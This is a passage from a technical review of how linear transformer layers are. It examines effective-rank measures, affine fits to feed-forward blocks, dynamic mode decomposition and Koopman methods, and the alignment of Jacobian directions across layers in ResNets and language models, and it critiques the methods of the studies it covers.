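The exact counts are much less reliable. At layer 3, the effective rank rises from 64 to 507 as the threshold falls from a tenth of the largest singular value to a hundred-millionth. With the default threshold of 10⁻⁵, the average over all layers is 392 in this sensitivity test but 561 in the main results. In another test, the pseudoinverse gives an effective rank of 44, and ridge regression, which penalises large entries in the map, gives 87.

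### Encoders and curved maps

Fu and colleagues found no such dip in RoBERTa, whose effective rank stayed high at every layer. RoBERTa is an encoder, so it processes text in both directions instead of predicting the next token as a decoder does. Fu and colleagues conclude that decoders compress information and encoders preserve it.

One encoder and three decoders are weak evidence for this, especially since one of the decoders, a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Qwen, showed only mild compression. The two designs also differ in that GPT-2 normalises a state before each computation, while RoBERTa normalises it after adding the skip connection. A state taken "after layer normalization" in RoBERTa may therefore already include the skip connection, which would keep the effective rank high regardless of what the layer computes.

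They then repeated the analysis with maps that can represent curved relationships. They replaced each state with the cosines of many random weighted sums of its coordinates and fitted a linear map between these features. The residual norms were lower than with the ordinary linear maps, and the effective rank stayed high at every layer, even in GPT-2.

We can learn little about the layers from either result. The ordinary residual norms are not valid ratios, so they can't serve as a baseline for the new ones. The new maps also predict cosines, which is a different task from predicting the states. Because the features share a large average, predicting that average for every token would already give a residual norm of about 0.6 under Fu and colleagues' scaling. The high effective rank mostly reflects the number of features they chose, since it grew from 49 with 50 features to 4,725 with 10,000.

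### Feed-forward networks on their own

For a whole layer, a map's error may come from missing context instead of non-linearity. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, avoided the problem by studying only the feed-forward networks, which work on each token alone. He fitted the best affine map from each network's input to its output, without the skip connection, and tested it on held-out text. These are the shares of variance explained in three small models with 12 layers each:

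| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.996 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Llama-160M | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Depth has no consistent effect. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M have the same width, depth and activation function (the non-linear step inside the network), but very different profiles, so training must determine much of the profile. The profiles hardly changed when Whipp replaced the Wikipedia text with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles. In a larger model, TinyLlama 1.1B, affine maps explained only 4 to 7 percent of the variance in the two layers he tested.

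He also tested whether a simple kind of non-linearity could explain the rest. Adding 16 products of weighted sums of the inputs improved the share explained by less than 0.01 in the typical layer and by 0.13 at most. The unexplained part is therefore more complicated than a few pairwise interactions.

Whipp warns that a poor fitting method can make a layer look far less linear than it is. In GPT-2's layer 1, a linear map trained by gradient descent for 3,000 steps explained about 25 percent of the variance, while the exact least-squares solution explained 95 percent. Gradient descent needed about 50,000 steps to converge because the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

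### A few directions can decide the score

A high score can also mislead, because every score so far weights directions by their variance. With C for the overlaps between prompt patterns at the two layers, as before, the linearity score equals

Σᵢⱼ σ₂ᵢ²Cᵢⱼ² / Σᵢ σ₂ᵢ²

so the widest directions count most. In the models with outlier features that *Model Internal Sleuthing* describes, a map could score up to 0.9 in the middle layers by predicting only one or two coordinates.

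In GPT-2's layer 2, an extreme case, an affine map explains 99.6 percent of the feed-forward network's total output variance but only 16 percent of the variance in the median output coordinate. The map's effective rank, which Whipp defines as the smallest rank that achieves 90 percent of the full map's score, is 1. Pythia-160M's layer 0, unlike GPT-2's layer 2, is close to linear in most of its coordinates. An affine map explains 92 percent of its total variance and 89 percent of the variance in the median coordinate, and the effective rank is 376.

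The narrow directions, along which the states vary little, also affect the model's output. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) tested this by keeping only the widest directions of GPT-2's states in layers 3 to 8. Keeping the eight widest, which hold about 95 percent of the variance, raised the perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that the model is choosing between. Keeping 256 directions, which hold 99.9 percent of the variance, still raised it to 145.

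Salfati also fitted linear maps to the contributions of whole layers, including attention. In Mistral 7B, the share these maps explained rose from 0.17 at the first layer to 0.58 at layer 15 and 0.93 at the last. In GPT-2, it was about 0.95 at every layer, which seems to contradict Whipp's figure of 0.22 for one of GPT-2's feed-forward networks.

The difference probably comes mostly from the method. Salfati's maps can only predict directions that together hold 95 percent of the contribution's total squared length, so the highest possible score is about 0.95. GPT-2 reaches this maximum at every layer, perhaps because only a few easily predicted directions make up the 95 percent. His formula also does not subtract the mean from the contributions, so a shift shared by all tokens, like the large one Quemy found in Pythia-160M, counts as explained. The rising trend in Mistral 7B is more informative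 because most of its scores are well below the maximum, but it may also reflect growth in the shared shift or in a few wide directions.

### Local maps and rotations

A single map per layer has to fit every token. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, instead fitted a separate map around each state, using only the states nearest to it. These maps can follow a curved relationship because the matrix changes from state to state, but they still can't use information from other tokens in the text.

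The local linear maps missed the next state by 0.41 of its length on average. Small neural networks fitted in the same way did no better overall (0.43), although they did slightly better where the errors were largest (0.57 compared with 0.62). This suggests that much of the error comes from the missing context, but the method may also contribute, because Yoo restricted the maps in the main comparison to rank 64, and a map of such low rank can't copy a state unchanged.

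The errors seem to affect the model's output. When Yoo replaced the real states with the predicted ones, larger errors tended to change the output more. The rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2.

Another approach is to remove the rotation from a layer's step and study what remains. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, did this for small transformers that they trained on synthetic logic puzzles, where the model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. For each layer, Vompa and Tammet found the rotation or reflection that brings its states closest to those of a chosen target layer. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem again, applied to the states themselves.

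Special vectors in the input mark each token's role, such as fact or conclusion. The hidden states became less similar to these vectors with depth, but aligning the states with the input restored much of the similarity. So the model had apparently kept the information and mostly rotated it. Vompa and Tammet also aligned the states with the last layer to see when the answer emerged. For a puzzle that needed δ steps of reasoning, this took about log₂ δ layers if every rule had one condition and about δ layers if every rule had three.

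After the best rotation aligns a layer's input with its output, the remaining difference includes any linear stretching as well as the non-linear changes the alignment is meant to isolate. For example, if a cloud of points has equal spread along two coordinates and a layer doubles the first coordinate, the layer is perfectly linear and has a linearity score of 1. The best rotation is no rotation, which leaves an error equal to 20 percent of the output's variance. Subtracting the least-squares prediction instead would also remove the stretching, although for a whole layer the remainder would still include the influence of other tokens.

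## Can one linear map describe every layer?

One linear map can follow the hidden states of Qwen2.5-3B closely through most of its layers. But a separate map for each layer predicted held-out data better in the three models where researchers compared both approaches. A single map assumes that every layer is roughly linear and that all the layers do roughly the same thing. Its advantage is that one can apply it repeatedly to predict hidden states many layers ahead, and its eigenvalues summarise the effect of doing so.

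### Fitting the map

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a method from fluid mechanics, fits one linear map to successive snapshots of a system. Applied along the depth of a network, it has four steps:

1. Pair every hidden state with the same prompt's state one layer later. Put the earlier state of each pair in a column of a matrix X and the later one in the same column of Y. With 100 prompts and 36 layers, there are 3,600 pairs.
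2. Compute the SVD of X and keep only the r largest singular values, so that X ≈ UΣVᵀ.
3. Form the matrix Ã = UᵀYVΣ⁻¹, which has just r rows and r columns. This is a least-squares map written in the coordinates of the r main directions.
4. Find the eigenvectors w of Ã, which are the vectors that Ã simply multiplies by a number λ, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives a mode YVΣ⁻¹w, a direction in the full space that the fitted map also multiplies by λ.

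If a state is a sum of modes, n layers multiply each mode's contribution by λⁿ, where λ is the mode's eigenvalue. A mode grows if |λ| is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Eigenvalues can also be complex, in which case they come in pairs and describe a rotation by a fixed angle per layer.

Singular values don't show whether a state grows or rotates over many layers. Suppose every layer multiplies a two-dimensional state by the matrix with rows (0, −2) and (0.5, 0), whose singular values are 2 and 0.5. The first layer doubles the length of the state (0, 1) by sending it to (−2, 0), but the second halves it again by sending it to (0, −1), and after four layers the state is back at (0, 1). The eigenvalues are i and −i, which have size 1 and an angle of 90°, so they correctly indicate rotation without lasting growth. The sizes of the eigenvalues are guaranteed to match the singular values only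 if the matrix is normal, meaning that its eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another.

Eigenvalues are less informative about long-run behavior when each layer has its own map, because the modes generally differ from one layer to the next. They can still help predict whether training will fail. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate map to each layer of transformers before training. The share of eigenvalues with magnitudes between 0.90 and 1.05 predicted which training runs would break down. A run that broke down had a higher share than a stable one in 99.5 percent of comparisons.

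### Why a non-linear system can have a linear description

Suppose every layer halves a coordinate p and adds p² to a second coordinate q. This map is nonlinear in p and q, but it becomes linear if we also track s = p², because each layer then turns (p, q, s) into (p/2, q + s, s/4).

The Koopman operator extends this idea to any system. It takes a function of the state, such as p², and returns the function's value one layer later. This operation is linear even if the layers are not, because the later value of a sum of two functions is the sum of their later values. However, an exact description usually needs infinitely many functions.

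Plain DMD tracks only the state's coordinates, so its link to the Koopman operator doesn't make it more accurate than any other least-squares map. In *Koopman Autoencoders Learn Neural Representation Dynamics*, Aswani and Jabari (2026) instead train a network to find functions of the state that change linearly from layer to layer.

### One map for 36 layers

Kayal and Dashti's test of DMD on language models used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. For each subject, Kayal and Dashti ran 100 questions through Qwen2.5-3B and fitted one map of rank 100. Each map therefore covers every layer but only one subject. Starting from the true state at each layer, the maps missed the next state by 0.184 of its length on average, with subjects ranging from 0.121 to 0.207. The accuracy varied greatly with depth:

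| Step | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Token embedding to layer 1 | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Steps between layers 3 and 33 | about 0.99 |
| Layer 35 to 36 | 0.73 |

The average over all steps except the first and last is 0.94, which implies that the two steps between layers 33 and 35 score only about 0.7 each. Six other Qwen and Llama models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, had similar profiles.

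Kayal and Dashti conclude that the network is nearly linear in its interior and strongly non-linear at both ends. But a single linear map can also fit a layer poorly because that layer applies a different linear map from the others. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1, and the first layer multiplies it by 10 and the next two by 1.1, giving 10, 11 and 12.1. The best single multiplier is 1.14, because least squares gives most weight to the largest numbers. This multiplier explains 0.22 of the first step and 0.999 of each of the other two, although all three layers are linear.

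Something similar probably happens in Qwen2.5-3B, because residual stream vectors get longer with depth, which gives the early states little weight in the fit. Separate maps for each layer don't show this collapse at the start. Razzhigaev and colleagues' linearity scores were close to 1 at every layer, and Whipp's affine maps explained 79 to 96 percent of the first feed-forward network's output in three small models. Predictions of the first step are also limited because a token's vector before the first layer in Qwen models depends only on the token itself, so no function of that vector, linear or not, could predict what attention will add from the rest of the prompt.

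The evidence for non-linearity is somewhat stronger at the output end. Quemy fitted a separate affine map to each step in Pythia-160M, and the map for the last step also fitted much less well than the one before. That step included the final normalisation, and the last step in Qwen2.5-3B may include it too. But normalisation can't explain the poor fit at the two steps before that, so the late layers probably also do something different from the middle ones.

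### What a score of 0.99 means

Kayal and Dashti define variance explained as 1 minus the square of the relative error, without centring the states. A score of 0.99 therefore means the error is a tenth as long as the next state. The identity baseline would reach the same score at any layer whose contribution is a tenth as long as its output. On the five subjects used to compare methods, the fitted map's average error was 22 percent below the identity's. Kayal and Dashti don't report the baseline layer by layer, so most of this advantage could come from the interior layers or from those at the ends.

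The average state also inflates the score. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, the mean was 0.95 times as long as a typical state. At that ratio, predicting the next layer's mean for every prompt would score about 0.90, and a map that scores 0.99 would explain about 90 percent of the differences between prompts. If the ratio were 0.98, a map with the same score would explain only 75 percent.

A single linear map can fit the average path almost regardless of what the layers do. The path has 36 steps in a space of 2,048 dimensions. As long as the 36 starting points are linearly independent, some linear map of rank 36 or less sends each one exactly to the next point on the path. A map of rank 100 can fit all these steps and much of the variation between prompts. So a good fit to the average path is not evidence that the layers all do the same thing.

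The usual form of centring would not fully solve this. *Centering Data Improves the Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Hirsh, Harris and colleagues, 2019) shows that centring the data for DMD is equivalent to adding a constant offset to the map. This offset would be the same for every layer, so the states would still contain the changes in the mean from one layer to the next. Subtracting each layer's own mean would leave only the differences between prompts.

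The errors also seem to be measured on the same prompts used to fit the map, since Kayal and Dashti describe no held-out set for them. This may understate the errors only slightly, because with 3,600 pairs, a map of rank 100 would explain only about 3 percent of unrelated data by chance. But the pairs come from just 100 prompts, and a prompt's states at neighbouring layers are very similar, so the true figure could be higher.

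Kayal and Dashti also tried kernel DMD, which implicitly tracks a very large set of non-linear functions. Its best error on the five subjects was 0.64, far worse than the 0.245 from predicting no change, and six of the ten kernel settings did worse than predicting zero. The best setting was also the narrowest kernel they tried, so an even narrower one might have worked better. They conclude that non-linear functions don't help, but the results probably reflect a poor fit by this particular kernel more than the linearity of the layers.

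### Topic fingerprints

The modes differ between subjects in a consistent way. Kayal and Dashti took the space spanned by the 50 modes that contributed most to each subject's states, then compared subjects by the angles between these spaces. For 72 percent of subjects, the nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category, such as the humanities, compared with about 24 percent by chance.

They also compared the fingerprints with the meanings of the subjects' names, as measured by a separate text model. For 75 percent of subjects, at least one of the three subjects with the nearest fingerprints was also among the three with the nearest names, compared with 16 percent expected by chance. The exceptions include college computer science, econometrics and computer security, which all had machine learning among their nearest fingerprints, perhaps because the model processes quantitative questions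 in similar ways.

The fingerprints are also reproducible. When Kayal and Dashti split each subject's questions into two halves and computed a fingerprint from each, 97 percent of first-half fingerprints were closest to the second-half fingerprint of the same subject. This figure ranged from 93 to 100 percent across the seven models.

It's less clear that the fingerprints describe how the model transforms a topic. Using all 100 modes worked as well as using 50, with 72 percent of nearest neighbours in the same category. All 100 modes span the same space as the columns of YVΣ⁻¹, so the eigenvalues and the division into modes no longer affect the result. The information about topics may lie mainly in which directions the states occupy, and an ordinary SVD might recover it just as well. Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they didn't compare their fingerprints with a topic's average state or its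 main directions.

### Reusing a layer without making it linear

A single linear map can fail because the layers are non-linear or because they differ from one another. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, tested only whether the layers are interchangeable, using vision transformers. These models cut an image into patches, treat each patch as a token, and add a "class token" for the whole image. The researchers replaced the 12 layers of the vision transformer DINOv2 with a few new transformer layers, applying each one several times in a row. In the three-layer version, one new layer replaced layers 1 to 7, another replaced 8 to 10, and the third replaced 11 and 12. They trained the new layers to reproduce the original hidden states at every depth.

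| Model | Image classification (accuracy, %) | Segmentation (overlap score) |
|---|---|---|
| Two reused layers | 81.2 | 39.6 |
| Three reused layers | 83.0 | 43.0 |
| Four reused layers | 83.2 | 43.6 |
| Original DINOv2, base size | 84.5 | 47.5 |
| Original DINOv2, small size | 80.9 | 44.6 |

The replacement mostly preserves classification performance, but performance on segmentation, which requires a label for every part of the image, falls below that of the smaller DINOv2. Each new layer also receives the index of the layer it is imitating and rescales its output accordingly, so the reused computation isn't identical at every layer. But in an earlier stage of training, adding this index raised accuracy only from 72.7 to 75.2 percent, so most of the performance doesn't depend on it.

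One layer for the whole network would probably not be enough. When Jacobs and colleagues swapped layers within the original model, replacing a layer with another from the same group preserved accuracy, but using one from a different group made it collapse. This suggests fitting one linear map per group of layers, which Kayal and Dashti also propose as a next step for language models.

Errors measured one layer at a time can be misleading. When Jacobs and colleagues trained the three new layers only to predict the next state from the true current one, the assembled model's classification accuracy was 3.9 percent. Gradually switching to training on the layers' own predictions raised it to 72.7 percent. Small errors at each step can produce states unlike any the new layers were trained on. Kayal and Dashti also started from the true state each time when they measured their average error of 0.184,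 so we can't tell from it whether their map could carry a state through all 36 layers.

Jacobs and colleagues also fitted linear maps, using rank-10 DMD on a larger DINOv2. They averaged the states within each token type and scaled each average to length 1. The eigenvalues fell just inside the unit circle, mostly near 1, and the researchers interpret this as a gentle contraction towards a final direction.

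Other evidence in the paper supports convergence. For instance, the average path bends back towards the original after a small disturbance. But the eigenvalues add little support. The identity baseline has all its eigenvalues at exactly 1, so the skip connection alone should produce eigenvalues near 1. Scaling every state to length 1 also removes any overall growth before the fit. Jacobs and colleagues fit no offset, so a direction that the states share at every depth would appear as another mode with an eigenvalue near 1.

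### Other tokens as an input

All the linear maps described so far ignore what attention brings in from other tokens. *Intrinsic Structure* includes it as an input to the system, as an engineer might include the force on a moving object. Let u(ℓ) be the output of attention in the next layer and ψ(x) a list of functions of the state. The model is

ψ(x(ℓ + 1)) ≈ Aψ(x(ℓ)) + Bu(ℓ)

Least squares fits the matrices A and B together. The functions are the state's coordinates along its main directions, as well as a set of randomly chosen waves that allow for some non-linearity. Only the eigenvalues of A describe the token's own dynamics.

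The study also directly compares a single map with separate maps. It measures the error on held-out data relative to the length of the vector ψ(x(ℓ + 1)):

| Model | One map for all layers | One map per layer | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.433 | 0.263 | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.417 | 0.326 | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.291 | 0.244 | 19% |

(The paper gives the differences as 39, 22 and 16 percent because it divides them by the larger error.) The eigenvalues also differed between neighbouring layers by a median of 3 to 12 times as much as they did between two halves of the data at one layer. The layers of these models therefore have measurably different maps. Using one map for every layer increased the error least in the largest model, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

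Attention's output, u, is part of the next state, so including it as an input gives the model part of the answer, and predicting the states for a new prompt would require running the real attention first. The token's own state x also influences u, so A depends on how we treat this overlap. Suppose that the next state is x + u and that u is 0.5x plus something from other tokens. If we fit the model with u as it is, A is 1 and the state seems merely to persist. If we first remove the part of u that depends on x, A is 1.5 and the state seems to grow by half at each layer.

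Both versions are valid. The first describes what happens to a state when attention's output is held fixed, and the second includes the state's effect on attention. In the three models, the state explained only 8 to 22 percent of the variance in attention's output, but switching to the second version changed the eigenvalues by 5 to 9 times as much as they differed between two halves of the data.

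The eigenvalues are well defined once the functions and the treatment of attention are fixed. *Intrinsic Structure* proves that they don't depend on the choice of coordinates and that, under certain conditions, their estimation error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. On Qwen3-8B-Base, quadrupling the data reduced the largest discrepancy between two halves of the data by about half, consistent with this rate. On GPT-2 small, the reduction was only about a third.

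After the logarithm of the state's length was added to the list of functions, the largest eigenvalue seemed to match how much the states grew per layer. It was 1.137, 1.107 and 1.291 in the three models, while the states grew by factors of 1.111, 1.077 and 1.326. The logarithm would not be expected to produce this match, because if a layer multiplies the length by 1.1, the logarithm increases by a constant, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1. An eigenvalue of 1.1 would be expected from the length itself, or from a coordinate along a growing direction.

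The modes are much less useful than the eigenvalues. The maps are far from normal, so their modes can't coincide with the main directions of the cloud. The study compared the two on a task in which GPT-2 small must name the person who receives something. Removing eight main directions at layer 9 reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 60 percent, compared with 25 percent for eight modes and at most 7 percent for random directions. The 16 modes most relevant to the task also changed from sample to sample, with a median overlap of 0.29.

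The main directions from an ordinary SVD were also better than modes for prediction. The study described each state by its coordinates along a few directions and used these to predict the state up to nine layers later. On a scale where 0 is the best possible choice of directions and 1 is a random choice, main directions scored 0.48 lower than modes one layer ahead and 0.12 lower nine layers ahead. Modes never overtook main directions, even over long distances, where modes might be expected to do better because they are the directions that the fitted map preserves.

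## Do different layers stretch the same directions?

Training often makes layers respond most strongly along the same few directions, but the match is partial in language models. For linear networks, there are proofs of how neighbouring layers line up. The pattern is clear in image classifiers with skip connections and looser in transformers. In all these cases, the directions are the singular vectors of weight matrices or Jacobians, not the main directions of the hidden states.

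### Linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another. With two layers and no skip connections, the output is W₂W₁x. The second layer affects how training changes the weights, but it doesn't let the network compute anything new, since W₂W₁ is just another matrix.

The proof uses gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Write G for the derivative of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁, and a dot for the rate of change during training. By the chain rule,

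Ẇ₁ = −W₂ᵀG  and  Ẇ₂ = −GW₁ᵀ

Multiplying the first equation by W₁ᵀ on the right and the second by W₂ᵀ on the left gives the same right-hand side, −W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ. Therefore W₂ᵀẆ₂ = Ẇ₁W₁ᵀ, and adding each side to its own transpose gives

d(W₂ᵀW₂)/dt = d(W₁W₁ᵀ)/dt

So W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ stays constant throughout training. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derived this law for the strengths of individual directions. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (Arora, Cohen and Hazan, 2018) proved it for whole matrices and any number of layers.

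If the difference is zero at the start, the layers are called balanced, and they stay balanced. Let Wₖ = UₖΣₖVₖᵀ, where the columns of Vₖ are the layer's input directions and those of Uₖ its output directions. Balance then means that

V₂Σ₂²V₂ᵀ = U₁Σ₁²U₁ᵀ

The two layers therefore have the same singular values, and the output directions of layer 1 are the input directions of layer 2. The inner factors cancel in the product, which leaves W₂W₁ = U₂Σ²V₁ᵀ. Three balanced layers, each with singular values 2 and 0.5, make a network with singular values 8 and 0.125. With two such layers, swapping the second layer's input directions would multiply each 2 by a 0.5, so both singular values of the product would be 1.

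Balanced layers all stretch the same component of the data, but that component can point in a new direction after every layer. The proof does not imply that V₁ equals V₂.

Layers can align without an exactly balanced start. Arora and colleagues point out that small initial weights are approximately balanced. Their equations also imply that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks any initial imbalance exponentially. *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) proves that no balance is needed when the task is to separate two classes that a flat boundary can divide. The weights then grow without limit while the imbalance stays fixed, so the imbalance becomes negligible relative to the weights. Each matrix approaches rank 1, and its output direction lines up with the next matrix's input direction.

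Real networks break the other assumptions because they contain non-linear functions and train in finite steps. Most language models also use the Adam optimiser or a variant, which rescales each weight's update separately, so W₂ᵀẆ₂ no longer equals Ẇ₁W₁ᵀ. Saxe and colleagues do not expect their solutions to stay accurate once a network becomes non-linear. For networks whose non-linear function sets negative numbers to zero (ReLU networks), Ji and Telgarsky cite a weaker law, under which the difference between the layers' squared norms stays constant during training. This law constrains the sizes of the matrices but not their directions.

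Ji and Telgarsky also tested AlexNet, an older image classifier. In each of its last three weight matrices, one direction accounted for an unusually large share of the matrix's total size. But they examined each matrix separately, so the test doesn't show whether these directions match between neighbouring layers.

### What a skip connection changes

With a skip connection, a linear layer multiplies its input by I + Aₖ. The same calculation gives

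Ȧ₁ = −(I + A₂)ᵀG  and  Ȧ₂ = −G(I + A₁)ᵀ

While the matrices Aₖ are small, both right-hand sides are close to −G. Layers that start near zero therefore learn nearly the same matrix, with the same input and output directions. This alignment is stronger than in plain linear networks, where only the output directions of one layer match the input directions of the next.

The argument covers linear layers with small contributions. Exact conservation laws for realistic networks are more limited. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) shows that a residual block has the same conservation laws with or without its skip connection. These laws concern the weights inside one block, so they don't by themselves determine how one block's directions relate to another's.

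### Residual Alignment in image classifiers

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, looked for shared directions in ResNets, which are image classifiers built from blocks with skip connections. They trained networks of 8 or 16 blocks on five sets of images and computed each block's residual Jacobian for individual images. They report four properties:

1. The hidden states of an image lie on a straight line, equally spaced.
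2. The top input and output directions of the residual Jacobians match each other, and they match across blocks.
3. In fully connected networks, the rank of each residual Jacobian is at most the number of classes.
4. The top singular value is inversely proportional to depth.

To test the second property, they took the top 30 singular vectors of block j's Jacobian and used them to rewrite block i's Jacobian as UⱼᵀJᵢVⱼ. If the blocks share their directions, the result is diagonal, with block i's singular values on the diagonal. For example, suppose Jᵢ stretches the two coordinate axes by 3 and 1. If block j has the same directions, the result has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). If block j's directions lie at 45° to the axes, the rows are (2, −1) and (−1, 2). In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, almost every pair of blocks gave a clear diagonal after training,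 while no pair did before.

A second set of plots swaps the roles of U and V to check that input directions match output directions. Even together, the two sets can't tell stretching from shrinking. For example, a layer that adds −0.5x to a one-number state x halves it. Its singular value is 0.5, and its input and output vectors have opposite signs, which cancel in both calculations. A stack of such layers would therefore give the same plots as a stack of layers that add 0.5x. In ResNets, the first and fourth properties help distinguish stretching from shrinking, because the states move steadily outwards.

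The fourth property also explains the equal spacing. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, the reciprocal of the top singular value rose linearly with depth after the fifth block, with a slope of 0.992. The i-th block after that point therefore has a top singular value of about 1/i and multiplies the coordinate along the shared direction by 1 + 1/i. A coordinate of 5 becomes 10, then 15, then 20, while the other coordinates do not change. Li and Papyan prove this for two classes, assuming each block's contribution is exactly its Jacobian times the state. With a constant singular value of 0.5, the coordinate would instead grow exponentially, from 5 to 7.5 to 11.25.

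In a control experiment, Li and Papyan removed the skip connections from a network, and the alignment between different blocks disappeared. They used 8 blocks because a 16-block network without skip connections failed to train. The result is good evidence that skip connections make blocks share a single set of directions. But the blocks of the plain network may still be related. The linear theory predicts a chain in which one layer's output directions are the next layer's input directions, and neither kind of plot would show it.

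Penalties on large weights probably contribute too. Li and Papyan analyse a simplified two-class problem in which the Jacobians can take any values but their squared singular values are penalised. They prove that one of the best solutions has every layer stretching the same direction by the same amount. For example, if two layers each add half of the same coordinate, they multiply it by 1.5² = 2.25. If they act on different coordinates, the penalty is the same but each coordinate is multiplied by only 1.5. In the real networks, stronger weight decay also strengthened the alignment, as did stochastic depth, which randomly skips blocks during training.

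Li and Papyan say that the pattern occurs in models that generalise well, but not all their networks do: the fully connected ones reached only 58.3 percent test accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also note that the properties hold for training images and may differ elsewhere, such as on the boundary between classes, where they saw exponential growth.

### Coupling in language models

*Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to more than 30 language models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. A transformer layer has a residual Jacobian for every pair of tokens, which describes how the layer's contribution to one token changes with the state of the other.

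Let J be one such Jacobian, with its K largest singular values sᵢ on the diagonal of S. Let U′ and V′ hold the top K singular vectors of a second Jacobian. The coupling matrix and the coupling score are

A = U′ᵀJV′  and  c = 1 − ‖A − S‖ / Σᵢ sᵢ

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the two Jacobians share their top directions in the same order. In the example with directions at 45°, A − S has the rows (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its size is 2. The singular values sum to 4, and the score is 0.5.

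Aubry and colleagues compared Jacobians in three ways:

- **Across depth.** For the last token of a question about the capital of France, the coupling matrices between layers 9 to 16 were close to diagonal in trained models. Untrained models showed no coupling between different layers.
- **Across tokens.** The Jacobians that describe each token's effect on itself were strongly coupled from one token to another. For effects between different tokens, the strength varied from pair to pair.
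- **During training.** In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, coupling started low and kept rising. It became strongest between neighbouring layers, so a match between two adjacent layers doesn't guarantee one between the first layer and the last.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) adapts the score to compare Jacobians of the same layer on unrelated inputs. Alignment reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was weaker in the middle layers, so even a single layer doesn't have one fixed set of top directions.

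The original score is hard to interpret because unrelated layers don't score zero. If no directions match, A is close to zero and the score is 1 − √(Σsᵢ²)/Σsᵢ. For K equal singular values, this is 1 − 1/√K. The main comparison between models sets K to a tenth of the width of the hidden state, so wider models start from a higher baseline:

| Width | K | Baseline, equal singular values | Baseline, singular values falling as 1/i |
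|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 77 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 4,096 | 410 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 8,192 | 819 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

A score of 0.8 could therefore mean substantial alignment in one model and almost none in another. The diagonal patterns in the coupling matrices are better evidence that alignment exists. The scores are more useful for comparing checkpoints of one model at a fixed K, though part of any change in score could come from the singular values themselves. Dividing by √(Σsᵢ²) instead of Σsᵢ would put the baseline near zero.

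### Straighter paths and exponential growth

Aubry and colleagues also measured how straight a token's path through the layers is. To compute their line-shape score, they rescale every step to length 1, then divide the number of steps, L, by the distance between the ends of the rescaled path. A straight line scores 1, and uncorrelated steps score about √L, which is 5.7 for 32 layers and 8.9 for 80. The average score was 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones.

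Training therefore makes the paths straighter, but they are still far from straight. In a 32-layer model with a score of 4.25, the rescaled path ends only 7.5 steps from its start. The average cosine between two of its steps is then

(7.5² − 32)/(32 × 31) ≈ 0.025

so a typical pair of steps is nearly perpendicular. Neighbouring steps could still be much more alike than distant ones. Aubry and colleagues cite scores of 2 to 3 for ResNets, which are straighter but also fall short of the perfect line in Residual Alignment.

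The spacing of the states also differs from that in ResNets. In most of the trained language models, a state's length grew roughly exponentially, by a nearly constant factor per layer. Aubry and colleagues measured this by taking the logarithm of the growth factor at each layer and dividing its variance across layers by its squared mean, which gives zero for perfectly exponential growth. In untrained models, the steps between states had roughly equal lengths instead.

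They suggest that coupling could explain both trends. If every layer had the same residual Jacobian USUᵀ and added this Jacobian times the state to the state, then l layers would multiply the coordinate along direction i by (1 + sᵢ)ˡ. A state along one of these directions would move in a straight line and grow exponentially. But the top singular values they measured show no consistent trend with depth across models, so equal singular values across layers are an assumption.

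Normalisation causes a more basic problem. Attention receives a normalised copy of the state, so lengthening one token's state by 1 percent while holding the others fixed doesn't change attention's contribution. Attention's Jacobian times the state is therefore essentially zero, even though attention's contribution is not. The same is approximately true of the feed-forward network when attention's contribution is small relative to the state. The linear equation therefore predicts that the state will barely change. The observed growth must come mainly from something the equation omits, such as larger contributions in later layers.

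### Coupling and benchmark scores

Across the language models, average coupling correlated with benchmark scores (R² = 0.8, p ≈ 10⁻⁹) more strongly than parameter count, number of layers or width did. Aubry and colleagues hypothesise that coupling produces simpler paths, which may help a model generalise.

The data don't establish this, because the models differ in many other ways. Several have 32 layers and a width of 4,096 but very different scores:

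| Model | Training tokens | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | 39.3 |
| OLMo 7B | 2.5 trillion | 43.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 51.0 |
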